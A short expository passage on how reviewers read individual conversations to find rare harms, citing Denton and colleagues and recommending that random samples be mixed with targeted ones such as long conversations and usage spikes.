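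Reading individual cases can uncover problems that no list includes. Denton and colleagues argue that developers need this qualitative insight even when it is too local or detailed to quantify. A reviewer who reads complaints about slow pages might notice that customers are waiting for the part that loads after the timer stops. But random reading is an inefficient way to find rare harms. If a problem affects one conversation in a thousand, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. It is better to read some conversations at random and select others where trouble is more likely, such as very long conversations and those from sudden increases in use or from accounts whose owners have just quit.
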